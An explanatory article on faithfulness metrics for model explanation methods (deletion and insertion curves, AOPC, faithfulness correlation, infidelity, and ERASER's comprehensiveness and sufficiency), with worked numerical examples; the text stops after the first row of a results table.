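# Faithfulness metrics for explanation methods: deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

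## What faithfulness metrics are for and what they score

A neural network computes its output through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can tell why it gave that output by reading the steps directly. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which produce short, readable accounts of why a model gave a particular output. A faithfulness metric scores only how well such an account reflects what the model used to produce the output. Most of these metrics remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, or keep only those parts, and record how the output changes.

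The score matters when someone acts on the explanation. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, mention a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the spurious feature behind a wrong prediction. Their main example is a US creditor, which is legally required to state its principal reasons for denying a loan. If those reasons come from an unfaithful explanation, the applicant may be given an innocuous reason while the real one stays hidden.

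### One prediction and its explanations

An invented film review reads, "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I laughed throughout." A classifier labels it positive with probability 0.94.

An attribution method gives each input feature a score for its importance to that one output. The features here are words, but they would be pixels in an image or columns in a table. "Superb" might get 0.40, "laughed" 0.25 and "thin" −0.15, where the minus sign means that the word counted against the positive label.

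Attention weights are part of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer updates its representation of each word by mixing in information from other positions, and the attention weights set how much one position draws on another. People sometimes read a large weight on "superb" as a sign that the word was important. In *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note that this reading is likely to be difficult to justify because the weights usually apply to representations that already blend several words, so a weight on a position is not a weight on the original word alone.

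A rationale is a set of words given as the reason for a model's prediction, without a score for each word. For this review, it could be "the acting is superb" together with "I laughed throughout".

A concept explanation uses properties a person would recognise, such as "praise for the actors", and locates them in the model's hidden layers. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) do this for film-review classifiers in *COCKATIEL*. They collect excerpts from reviews that the model places in one class and record the last layer's activations for each excerpt. They then factor the resulting matrix into two smaller non-negative matrices, one holding recurring directions (the concepts) and the other holding the amount of each concept in each excerpt. To rank the concepts, they vary these amounts at random and measure how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. Finally, they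 mask words one at a time to find which words raise each concept, because a person has to read the associated text to name a direction.

### How the methods arrive at their scores

The simplest attribution method takes the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one input feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradients can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the function's only feature gets no credit for the output.

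Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input x′, such as a black image, to the real input x. The score of feature i is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, where F is the model's output. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random words missing, or random patches greyed out if the input is an image. LIME records the model's output on each copy and fits a small linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

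Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is the weighted average change in the model's output when that feature is added to each possible subset of the other features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed a family of approximations called SHAP.

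Grad-CAM works on convolutional image networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of coarse grids, each showing where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). It then stretches the result to the size of the image to give a heat map of regions.

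A concept bottleneck model differs from all of these because the explanation is part of the model's design. It maps the input features to interpretable concepts and then predicts the output from those concepts (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *What Makes a Good Explanation?*).

These procedures often disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), starting from (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give each feature one half, because neither has any effect until the other is present. Both calculations are correct, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Explanations of real models also differ widely. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation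 between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Someone with two different heat maps for one prediction needs grounds for choosing between them, and may be tempted to choose the one that looks right.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper that much later work builds on, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Their example is a text generator trained on human-written explanations. It learns to produce the sort of thing people say, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to the classifier it is supposed to explain. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For instance, a judge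 who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might take the accompanying explanation for the model's actual grounds.

A faithful explanation can also look wrong to a reader, and this case is easier to overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with religion. The training data support this explanation, at least for "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them from the atheism class. If an annotator had marked the words that make a post atheist, this explanation would have scored close to zero for agreement, while a false one listing "God" and "belief" would have scored well.

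This is why agreement with human annotators cannot show faithfulness. Annotators mark what supports the label in their own reading of the text. They can be very consistent. On the film reviews in ERASER, individual annotators matched the majority vote with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But that figure is calculated from the annotations alone, without the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat overlap with human rationales as evidence of plausibility only, and measure faithfulness by other means.

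Jacovi and Goldberg add two arguments. A person who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already have to understand the model, and would then have no need of the explanation. And an explanation method ought to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, whereas human labels and rationales carry assumptions about what the model *should* have done. (When the classifier calls a hostile review positive, the interesting question is which words misled it, and a human rationale for "negative" is no help with that.)

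They extend the warning to user studies. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights would be entirely unfaithful to what the model used.

### Why the tests are indirect

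Researchers normally cannot replace human judgement with a comparison between the explanation and the model's true reasons, because they have no list of those reasons. They can print every weight and activation of a network, but turning those numbers into reasons is the job of the explanation being tested. Sun (2026) writes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

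Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the faithfulness tests of their day. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two identically behaving models differently is unfaithful. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so a faithful explanation should not change sharply when the input barely changes. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Tests that erase words and measure the effect on the output rely on this third assumption.

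Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and the linearity assumption is easy to violate. In the review "superb acting, superb music", deleting either "superb" may barely change the prediction because the other one suffices, while deleting both may reverse it. The two words therefore look unimportant when tested one at a time. Joint effects also caused the conflicting results for min(x₁, x₂).

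Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished three reasons a score might fail to drop when the top-ranked pixels change: the attribution method is at fault, the model behaves oddly, or the altered image is so unnatural that the output means little. They turned instead to axioms, mathematical properties that any good method should have. Axioms rule out some methods but still leave more than one. For example, integrated gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness but divide the credit differently.

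Jacovi and Goldberg argued for measuring the degree to which a method is faithful, either for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. They reasoned that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so every method will go wrong on some input, and proving once more that a method is not perfectly faithful teaches little. Most of the metrics in use return a number on a scale, but the literature is divided on whether that number measures the degree of faithfulness or something else.

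### The parts of a removal test

A removal test takes features away from an input and records the change in the model's output. Shanklin and colleagues give a notation that fits most versions, in which s(x) is the model's score for the class it predicted for input x. The score may be the class's probability or its logit (the raw value before conversion into a probability). The class stays fixed throughout the test. For example, if removing some words from a review lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.94 to 0.10, the score falls by 0.84. The classifier now predicts "negative" with probability 0.90, so an experimenter who switched to the newly predicted class would record a fall of only 0.04.

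The experimenter then ranks the features from highest to lowest attribution score and takes the top k as the set S. If the explanation is a rationale, there is nothing to rank, and S is the rationale itself.

The experimenter then needs something to put in place of the removed features, which many papers call the baseline. A network generally requires input of a certain form, and an image cannot have missing pixels, so a "removed" pixel becomes black, grey or blurred. In text, the experimenter can delete the word or replace it with a mask token. The choice matters because the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data (an out-of-distribution input), and the output may then reflect how unusual the input is.

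The change in score is s(x) − s(x∖S), where x∖S is the input without the features in S. Suppose deleting "superb" and "laughed" from the film review lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.55, a drop of 0.39. This drop is hard to interpret alone, because deleting any two words might lower the score. The baseline is therefore a random ranking, which orders the words by chance. If deleting two randomly chosen words lowers the score by only 0.03 on average, the explanation has identified something that the model's output depends on.

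Experimenters vary this design. They may keep S and remove everything else, in which case the model's score should stay high if the explanation is good. They may repeat the test for many values of k and average the results or take the area under a curve. They may also use the size of the attribution scores as well as their order, and check whether the scores predict how much the output changes. Attention weights can be tested this way if they are treated as scores for words. A concept in a hidden layer has to be removed inside the model because it is not part of the input.

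Researchers hold four views on how to run such tests and what to conclude from them. Some test the model exactly as it is, because that model produced the output being explained. Others retrain the model after the removal, or prepare it beforehand for inputs with gaps, so that a fall in the output reflects lost information and not an unfamiliar input. A third group prefers cases with a known answer. For example, they plant a telltale word in the training data and check whether the explanation finds it. The fourth view, held by Shanklin and colleagues, is that each metric tests a different claim one might read into an explanation, so the right metric depends on what the explanation is for.

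## Deletion and insertion curves

The simplest removal tests leave the model unchanged, because the explanation is about that model. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue for using such tests with image classifiers. Researchers had mostly scored heat maps by how well they matched boxes that people had drawn around objects. That rewards plausibility. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a heat map that correctly highlights the road scores lower. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that taking people out of the evaluation keeps it "true to the classifier's own view on the problem".

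The approach needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture, and it needs no human labels. A drawback is that many of the altered images may be out of distribution.

### From pixel flipping to AOPC

The test began as a check on one attribution method. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, until every pixel has a score. To check whether these scores were meaningful, they took a network trained on handwritten digits, coded white pixels as −1 and black ones as 1, and flipped pixels by multiplying them by −1.

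In a test on about 1,000 images of threes and about as many of fours, the network's score for the correct digit fell sharply when the pixels with the highest layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores were flipped first. It fell only slowly when the flipping began with pixels whose LRP scores were closest to zero. Some of the high-scoring pixels were blank, because the blank space on the left of a three is evidence that it is not an eight. Flipping those pixels turned a three into an eight.

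Flipping pixel values suits images of digits because nearly every pixel is close to black or white and so has an obvious opposite. Photographs are harder to alter this way, and Bach and colleagues warned that covering part of one with a grey box may hide a flower but will not hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

Several of the same researchers took the idea to photographs. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ordered the squares by the heat map, and overwrote them one after another with random pixel values. They chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if *arbitrary* new content there lowered the score. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image and L steps it is

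AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k squares have gone. The published figure is the average over all images, and higher is better. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the top of the ranking and not about how a heat map sorts the irrelevant parts. They repeated each run ten times to average out the random values, so one heat map took about 1,000 model calls.

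LRP had the highest AOPC on all three photograph collections. Plain gradient heat maps did worse than a random ranking on SUN397 but, with the same classifier, beat it on MIT Places, at least over the early steps. The classifier was trained on MIT Places images, and Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients become uninformative on photographs unlike the training data. An AOPC therefore evaluates a method only for a particular network and set of images.

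Samek and colleagues considered retraining the classifiers because LRP was designed for networks with a slightly different training objective. They decided against it, partly because they wanted to use other researchers' classifiers unmodified.

### The deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues continued removing pixels until none were left, and added the reverse procedure, in which pixels are put back. Their attribution method, RISE, runs the classifier on thousands of copies of an image, each with random parts dimmed. Each pixel's importance is the average class score over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. Their deletion and insertion scores apply to any method that ranks pixels.

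Suppose the input x has d features and N are removed per step, giving K = d/N steps. Let Sₖ be the set of the kN highest-ranked features. Then x∖Sₖ is the input without those features, and x^Sₖ is the input with only those features.

1. For the deletion curve, start from the full input and record s(x).
2. Overwrite the next N features in the ranking with the replacement and record the score again. Continue until nothing of the original input remains.
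3. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of features removed and compute the area under the curve.
4. For the insertion curve, start from an empty input, restore N features at a time in the same order, and compute the area in the same way.

With the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines, the two areas are

Deletion = (1/K) × Σₖ₌₁ᴷ ½[s(x∖Sₖ₋₁) + s(x∖Sₖ)]

Insertion = (1/K) × Σₖ₌₁ᴷ ½[s(x^Sₖ₋₁) + s(x^Sₖ)].

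If s is a probability, both scores lie between 0 and 1. A good explanation has a low deletion score, because the class probability drops sharply early on, and a high insertion score, because the probability rises early on.

The deletion score gives nearly the same information as AOPC. If two rankings of the same input are tested with the same removal steps and the same replacement, and removal continues until the whole input is gone, the two scores always agree on which ranking is better. In practice, differences come from stopping early and from what replaces the removed parts of the input.

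Petsiuk and colleagues replaced deleted pixels with a constant value but started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image. Restoring pixels on a blank canvas creates sharp edges, so the classifier may predict a balloon if the restored region happens to be oval. Blurring the canvas avoids those edges. For deletion, though, blurring a small region removes too little, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. These reasons are sensible, but they are judgements about how classifiers behave, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found that a different replacement can change which attribution method scores best.

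Each curve takes K + 1 model calls. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing one pixel at a time takes 50,177 calls per curve. Removing 224 at a time cuts this to 225. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, instead save calls by evaluating the curve only at randomly chosen steps and averaging the results. This estimate is correct on average, and they bound its error. For scores between 0 and 1, their bound implies that an average over 200 sampled steps is within 0.1 of the full average at least 96% of the time. That margin is loose for a single image, but averaging over many images reduces the error.

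According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), researchers usually go through every pixel, but some published studies have stopped at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Deletion scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same stopping point, step size and replacement.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ImageNet photographs with two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. One of the methods, the sliding window, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the classifier's score changes.

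| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

Both scores rank the four methods in the same order on both networks, which is encouraging. But RISE builds its heat maps by dimming parts of the image and measuring the change in the class score, which is close to what the metric does, so its lead is not very surprising. Petsiuk and colleagues' remark that the values are better for ResNet50, the stronger classifier, is true only of insertion. All four methods have lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG16, probably because a less confident classifier's deletion curve starts lower and has less area under it. If so, comparing deletion scores between models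 is misleading.

The table also has no random ranking. *Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) included one in a later comparison of insertion scores. For one network, the random ranking scored 0.233 and RISE scored 0.546. Gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, scored 0.194. This was worse than random, but would have looked like a modest success without the random ranking for comparison.

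### A worked example

For example, a model that adds up its features' contributions might score 0.1 on an empty input. If its four features contribute 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the full input scores 0.9.

The best ranking puts the largest contribution first. The deletion curve then passes through 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the trapezoid rule gives an area of ¼ × (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.05) = 0.375. The insertion curve for the same ranking passes through 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with an area of 0.625.

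Reversing the ranking changes the deletion curve to 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, with an area of 0.625, and lowers the insertion score to 0.375. Random rankings average 0.5 on both. Deletion scores for this model can therefore range only from 0.375 to 0.625, so even a perfect explanation cannot score near 0. The scores also depend on step size. Removing two features at a time raises the best deletion score from 0.375 to 0.40, even though the model and explanation are the same.

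In both rankings the two scores add up to 1.0, and this holds for every ranking of an additive model. Write e for the empty score and cᵢ for the contribution of feature i. Keeping only the set S gives e plus the contributions inside S. Removing S gives e plus the contributions outside S. Together they make 2e + Σcᵢ, which equals s(x) + e whatever S is. The two curves therefore sum to s(x) + s(empty) at every step, and so do their areas:

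Deletion + Insertion = s(x) + s(empty) = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0.

For an additive model, if deletion and insertion use the same replacement values, a ranking that lowers the deletion score by 0.05 raises the insertion score by exactly 0.05, so reporting both scores is redundant.

### Why the two scores can disagree

When both curves use the same replacement, deletion and insertion can rank explanations differently only if features interact. Suppose a review contains "superb" twice and "funny" once. An empty review scores 0.1, "funny" adds 0.2, and "superb" adds 0.6 whether it appears once or twice, so the full review scores 0.9.

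Ranking A is "superb", "superb", "funny", and ranking B is "superb", "funny", "superb". The deletion curve for A passes through 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of 0.57, and the curve for B passes through 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, for an area of 0.70. A does better on deletion because the score drops sharply only after both copies of "superb" are removed, and A removes them first. On insertion, A has 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, for an area of 0.63, while B has 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, for an area of 0.70. B does better on insertion because one copy of "superb" is enough, so restoring the second before "funny" does not raise the score. The two metrics disagree because A starts with the words that must be removed for the prediction to fail, while B starts with the words that are enough to produce it.

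Whether features interact depends on the scale on which the score is recorded. Features whose effects on a classifier's logits are additive still interact when the score is a probability, because the same change in logit moves a probability of 0.5 much further than a probability of 0.99.

The identity also requires deletion and insertion to use the same replacement for removed features. RISE uses black for deletion and blur for insertion. The two scores can then disagree even for an additive model, because each feature's contribution is measured relative to its replacement.

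The early steps of deletion also test the network on images close to the original, while the early steps of insertion test it on images close to an empty canvas. Fel and colleagues point out that these first steps largely determine both scores, and they consider insertion less relevant for this reason. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also favors deletion, and adds that sharp heat maps do better on deletion while spread-out maps do better on insertion because they bring in more secondary information. The argument for deletion has merit, since the prediction that needs explaining is the one for the original image. But both papers introduced their own attribution methods, so neither is a neutral source. Fel and colleagues' best variant scored 0.370 on insertion, compared with 0.546 for RISE, and *Making Sense of Dependence* reports strong insertion results for RISE and the best deletion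 results for its own method.

### When the best order gives the best subsets

People often take the top pixels in a heat map, for example the top 10%, to be the ones that matter most. An ordering with the best possible area under the curve does not guarantee this, but Møller and colleagues state a condition under which it does.

For each size n, let Tₙ be the set of n features that gives the highest score when the model receives only those features. The condition, which they call monotonicity, is that Tₙ is always contained in Tₙ₊₁. At step n, no insertion curve can be higher than the score of Tₙ. If monotonicity holds, a single ordering can reach this maximum at every step by adding one feature at a time, and any ordering that falls short at some step has a smaller area under its curve. Leaving ties aside, the ordering with the best insertion score therefore gives the best subset of every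 size. The same argument works for deletion if Tₙ is the set of n features whose removal lowers the score most.

Additive models meet the condition because the best n features are those with the n largest contributions. The review with two copies of "superb" fails it for deletion. The best single word to remove is "funny", which lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, but the best pair to remove is both copies of "superb", which lowers it to 0.3. The ordering with the lowest deletion score starts with a "superb", even though removing that word alone doesn't change the score. Insertion can also fail the condition when some features work only together. If two words add 0.6 together and nothing separately, while a third adds 0.2 alone, the third word is the best single choice but is not in the best pair.

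Møller and colleagues, who train a network to produce heat maps with good areas under these curves, concede that monotonicity is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models", but argue that anyone who presents a single heat map already assumes it, because otherwise each cut-off would need its own map. This argument is fair to someone who reads the top 10% as the best 10%, but less fair to someone who reads the map as a list of average contributions, as Shapley values are. An average can be correct without identifying the best subset of a given size.

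### Checking the numbers as well as the order

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the attributions. A method that gives "superb" an attribution of 0.40 and one that gives it 0.90 will get the same result if they rank the words in the same order. Shanklin and colleagues put metrics that use the attribution values in a separate group, because those metrics test whether the attributions predict or track how much the model's score changes.

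In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) ran a deletion test whose curves crossed. On a handwritten zero, they compared integrated gradients with occlusion, which scores each pixel by the drop in output when that pixel alone is set to zero. Removing pixels in occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. The area under each curve would not have shown this crossover. They concluded that occlusion describes pixels in isolation and that integrated gradients better capture the combined effect of many pixels.

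The property they proposed is sensitivity-n. An explanation φ satisfies it if, for every set S of exactly n features,

Σᵢ∈S φᵢ = s(x) − s(x∖S).

Sensitivity-n is the completeness property of integrated gradients when n equals the total number of features, and the definition of occlusion when n = 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that the five methods they studied satisfy it for all n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. For example, removing either copy of "superb" leaves the score unchanged, so sensitivity-1 requires both to have an attribution of 0. Removing both lowers the score by 0.6, so sensitivity-2 requires their attributions to add up to 0.6, which is impossible if both are 0.

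Since exact agreement is unattainable, they measured how close each method comes. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features from an input and computed the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation, then averaged over 1,000 inputs. In all their experiments, Occlusion's correlation fell steadily as n grew. On a very shallow network for film reviews, all the methods gave equivalent results and correlated almost perfectly at nearly every n, which suggests that context had little effect on how the network added up words.

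Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned this into a metric called faithfulness correlation. The experimenter fixes one set size, draws random sets of that size, and reports

corr( Σᵢ∈S φᵢ , s(x) − s(x∖S) ).

The replacement can be a value other than zero, such as the average of the training data. Bhatt and colleagues caution that a sample of sets may give a poor estimate, since the number of possible sets is usually enormous. The formula is also limited because correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution leaves the result unchanged. Adding the same constant to every attribution also leaves it unchanged, because all the sets have the same size.

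Infidelity does take scale into account. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as the expected squared error of the explanation's prediction:

Infidelity = E[ (Iᵀφ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ].

I is a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the experimenter chooses. Iᵀφ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results. A lower score is better, and 0 means that the explanation exactly predicts how the model's output responds to every tested change.

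Three explanations of the additive model from the worked example show how the metrics differ. Each feature equals 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the test covers all six pairs of features.

| Attributions | Deletion | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 (correct) | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 (exaggerates the first) | 0.375 | 0.96 | 0.041 |
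| 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 (doubles everything) | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

All three explanations get the same deletion score. Correlation is only slightly lower for the exaggerated explanation and is perfect for the doubled one, while infidelity penalises the doubled one most. Whether this matters depends on how people use the attributions. Any of the three explanations correctly shows which feature ranks first, but someone who reads 0.8 as meaning that removing the feature would lower the model's output by 0.8 would be wrong, because the actual drop is half that.

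Infidelity needs some care with units, because the formula takes a rate per unit of change. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between rates and contributions with a forecast of capital equal to 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, where the investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second. The rates are 1.05 and 10, but the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000, so the second investment ranks higher by rate and the first by contribution. Both rankings are correct, because they measure different things. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing explanations that give rates separately from those that give contributions.

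A bigger difficulty is choosing the perturbation I. Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation minimises infidelity for several choices of I, and found that familiar methods were optimal. Occlusion is optimal if I sets one feature at a time to zero, the gradient if I changes one feature by a vanishingly small amount, and Shapley values if I removes sets of features with a particular weighting by size. They present this as a strength, since one formula unifies many methods and suggests new ones. But when existing methods are compared, the choice of perturbation can determine which one scores best. For images, Yeh and colleagues justify removing whole squares on the grounds that removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

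## Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the ERASER benchmark

The words in a rationale have no scores, so they cannot be ranked to draw a deletion or insertion curve. DeYoung and colleagues instead test a rationale by running the classifier twice more, once on the text without the rationale and once on the rationale alone. Their benchmark, ERASER, applies this test to seven text datasets in which people have also marked the words that support the right answer.

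The two ideas behind the test come from Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They require a rationale to be sufficient, meaning that it predicts the label as well as the full text does, and comprehensive, meaning that the leftover text predicts the label clearly worse. They also require it to be compact, with few words in few unbroken stretches. DeYoung and colleagues turned the first two conditions into scores. For a text x with rationale r, where s is the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text,

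Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x∖r)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(r).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The second name is confusing, because a low sufficiency score means that the rationale suffices. Suppose the film review has probability 0.94 and the rationale is "the acting is superb" plus "I laughed throughout". If the probability is 0.10 without these words and 0.97 with only these words, comprehensiveness is 0.84 and sufficiency is −0.03. Sufficiency is negative because the model is slightly more confident in the excerpt than in the whole review, which makes sense because the excerpt leaves out the comment about the thin plot. Negative comprehensiveness is more worrying, since removing the rationale should not make the model more confident.

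### From scores to a rationale

Attribution methods and attention weights give every word a score, so DeYoung and colleagues first convert the scores into a rationale by taking the k highest-scoring words, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. Annotators marked about 9% of the tokens (words and punctuation marks) in the film reviews, which average 774 tokens, so k is roughly 70. For e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, k is about 4.

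This keeps the test's computation low, but the number of words people mark does not indicate how many the model uses. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, add that k is hard to choose when a dataset has no human rationales, and that scores from datasets with different values of k are not comparable.

DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several lengths, adapting the AOPC that Samek and colleagues used for images. They take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens as the rationales r₁ to r₅ and compute

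AOPC comprehensiveness = (1/6) × Σₖ₌₀⁵ [s(x) − s(x∖rₖ)].

The rationale r₀ is empty, so its term is zero. The sufficiency version replaces x∖rₖ with rₖ. Percentages suit texts of very different lengths better than fixed counts, but they don't remove the problem entirely. The top 1% of an average medical article in ERASER is 48 tokens, while the top 5% of an average e-SNLI pair is less than one token.

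### Seven datasets and their human rationales

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average tokens | Share marked by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% |
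| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or leaves open another | 16 | 27.3% |

The shares in the last column come from the training data. In several of the datasets, annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the label but not all of it, so a method could score lower for finding good evidence that nobody had marked. DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in parts of three datasets. For Evidence Inference, they hired four medical professionals, who spent about half an hour on each article. In the validation data for Movie Reviews, the share of text marked as evidence is 7% under the original annotation and 19% in the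 subset with exhaustive annotation.

ERASER has three measures of agreement with these rationales:

- Token F1 combines precision (the share of selected tokens that annotators marked) with recall (the share of marked tokens that the method selected).
- IOU F1 compares stretches of text. It counts a selected stretch as a match if the tokens it shares with a human one make up more than half of all the tokens in either. "Acting is superb and" matches "the acting is superb", because they share three tokens out of five.
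- AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is for methods that score every token. It traces precision and recall as the cut-off for selecting a token moves from strict to lenient.

These measures concern plausibility, so DeYoung and colleagues report them separately from the faithfulness scores. Annotators' highlights also depend partly on their instructions, which don't constrain a classifier. In e-SNLI, for instance, annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence if the two sentences contradicted each other, and could highlight words only in the second sentence if the answer was "neutral".

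### Models that see only the extracted words

Some models in ERASER work in two stages. An extractor selects words from the text as the rationale, and a separate predictor classifies the text from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues call these models "inherently faithful", provided the two stages are independent, because everything the predictor used is in the rationale. For these models, they report only agreement with human rationales.

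The exemption is too generous, because Yu and colleagues had already described how such a system can go wrong. An extractor that has worked out the label itself could pass on the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other, and the predictor would learn to infer the label from that signal. The predictor would then use only the extracted word, but the word wouldn't explain why the text received its label. In a similar case, an extractor that was given the predicted label selected ". looks", "no" and "no" from a review of a beer that was "really cloudy" and "looks pretty gross".

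Comprehensiveness is the condition that catches this failure, because the real evidence stays in the leftover text. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a third model to predict the label from the leftover text, and trained the extractor to make that model fail. ERASER exempts two-stage models from this check, even though Yu and colleagues had introduced it for such models.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a less obvious case in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). An extractor may base its decision on one phrase but pass on a different one, selected to produce the same answer from the predictor. The rationale is then faithful to the predictor but not to the system as a whole.

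### Results for attention, gradients, LIME and random scores

For models that read the whole text, DeYoung and colleagues compared three word-scoring methods against a random ranking, averaged over ten runs. On each dataset, all four rankings explain the same classifier, so differences in their scores do not come from the model. Each cell gives AOPC comprehensiveness (higher is better), then AOPC sufficiency (lower is better).

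| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
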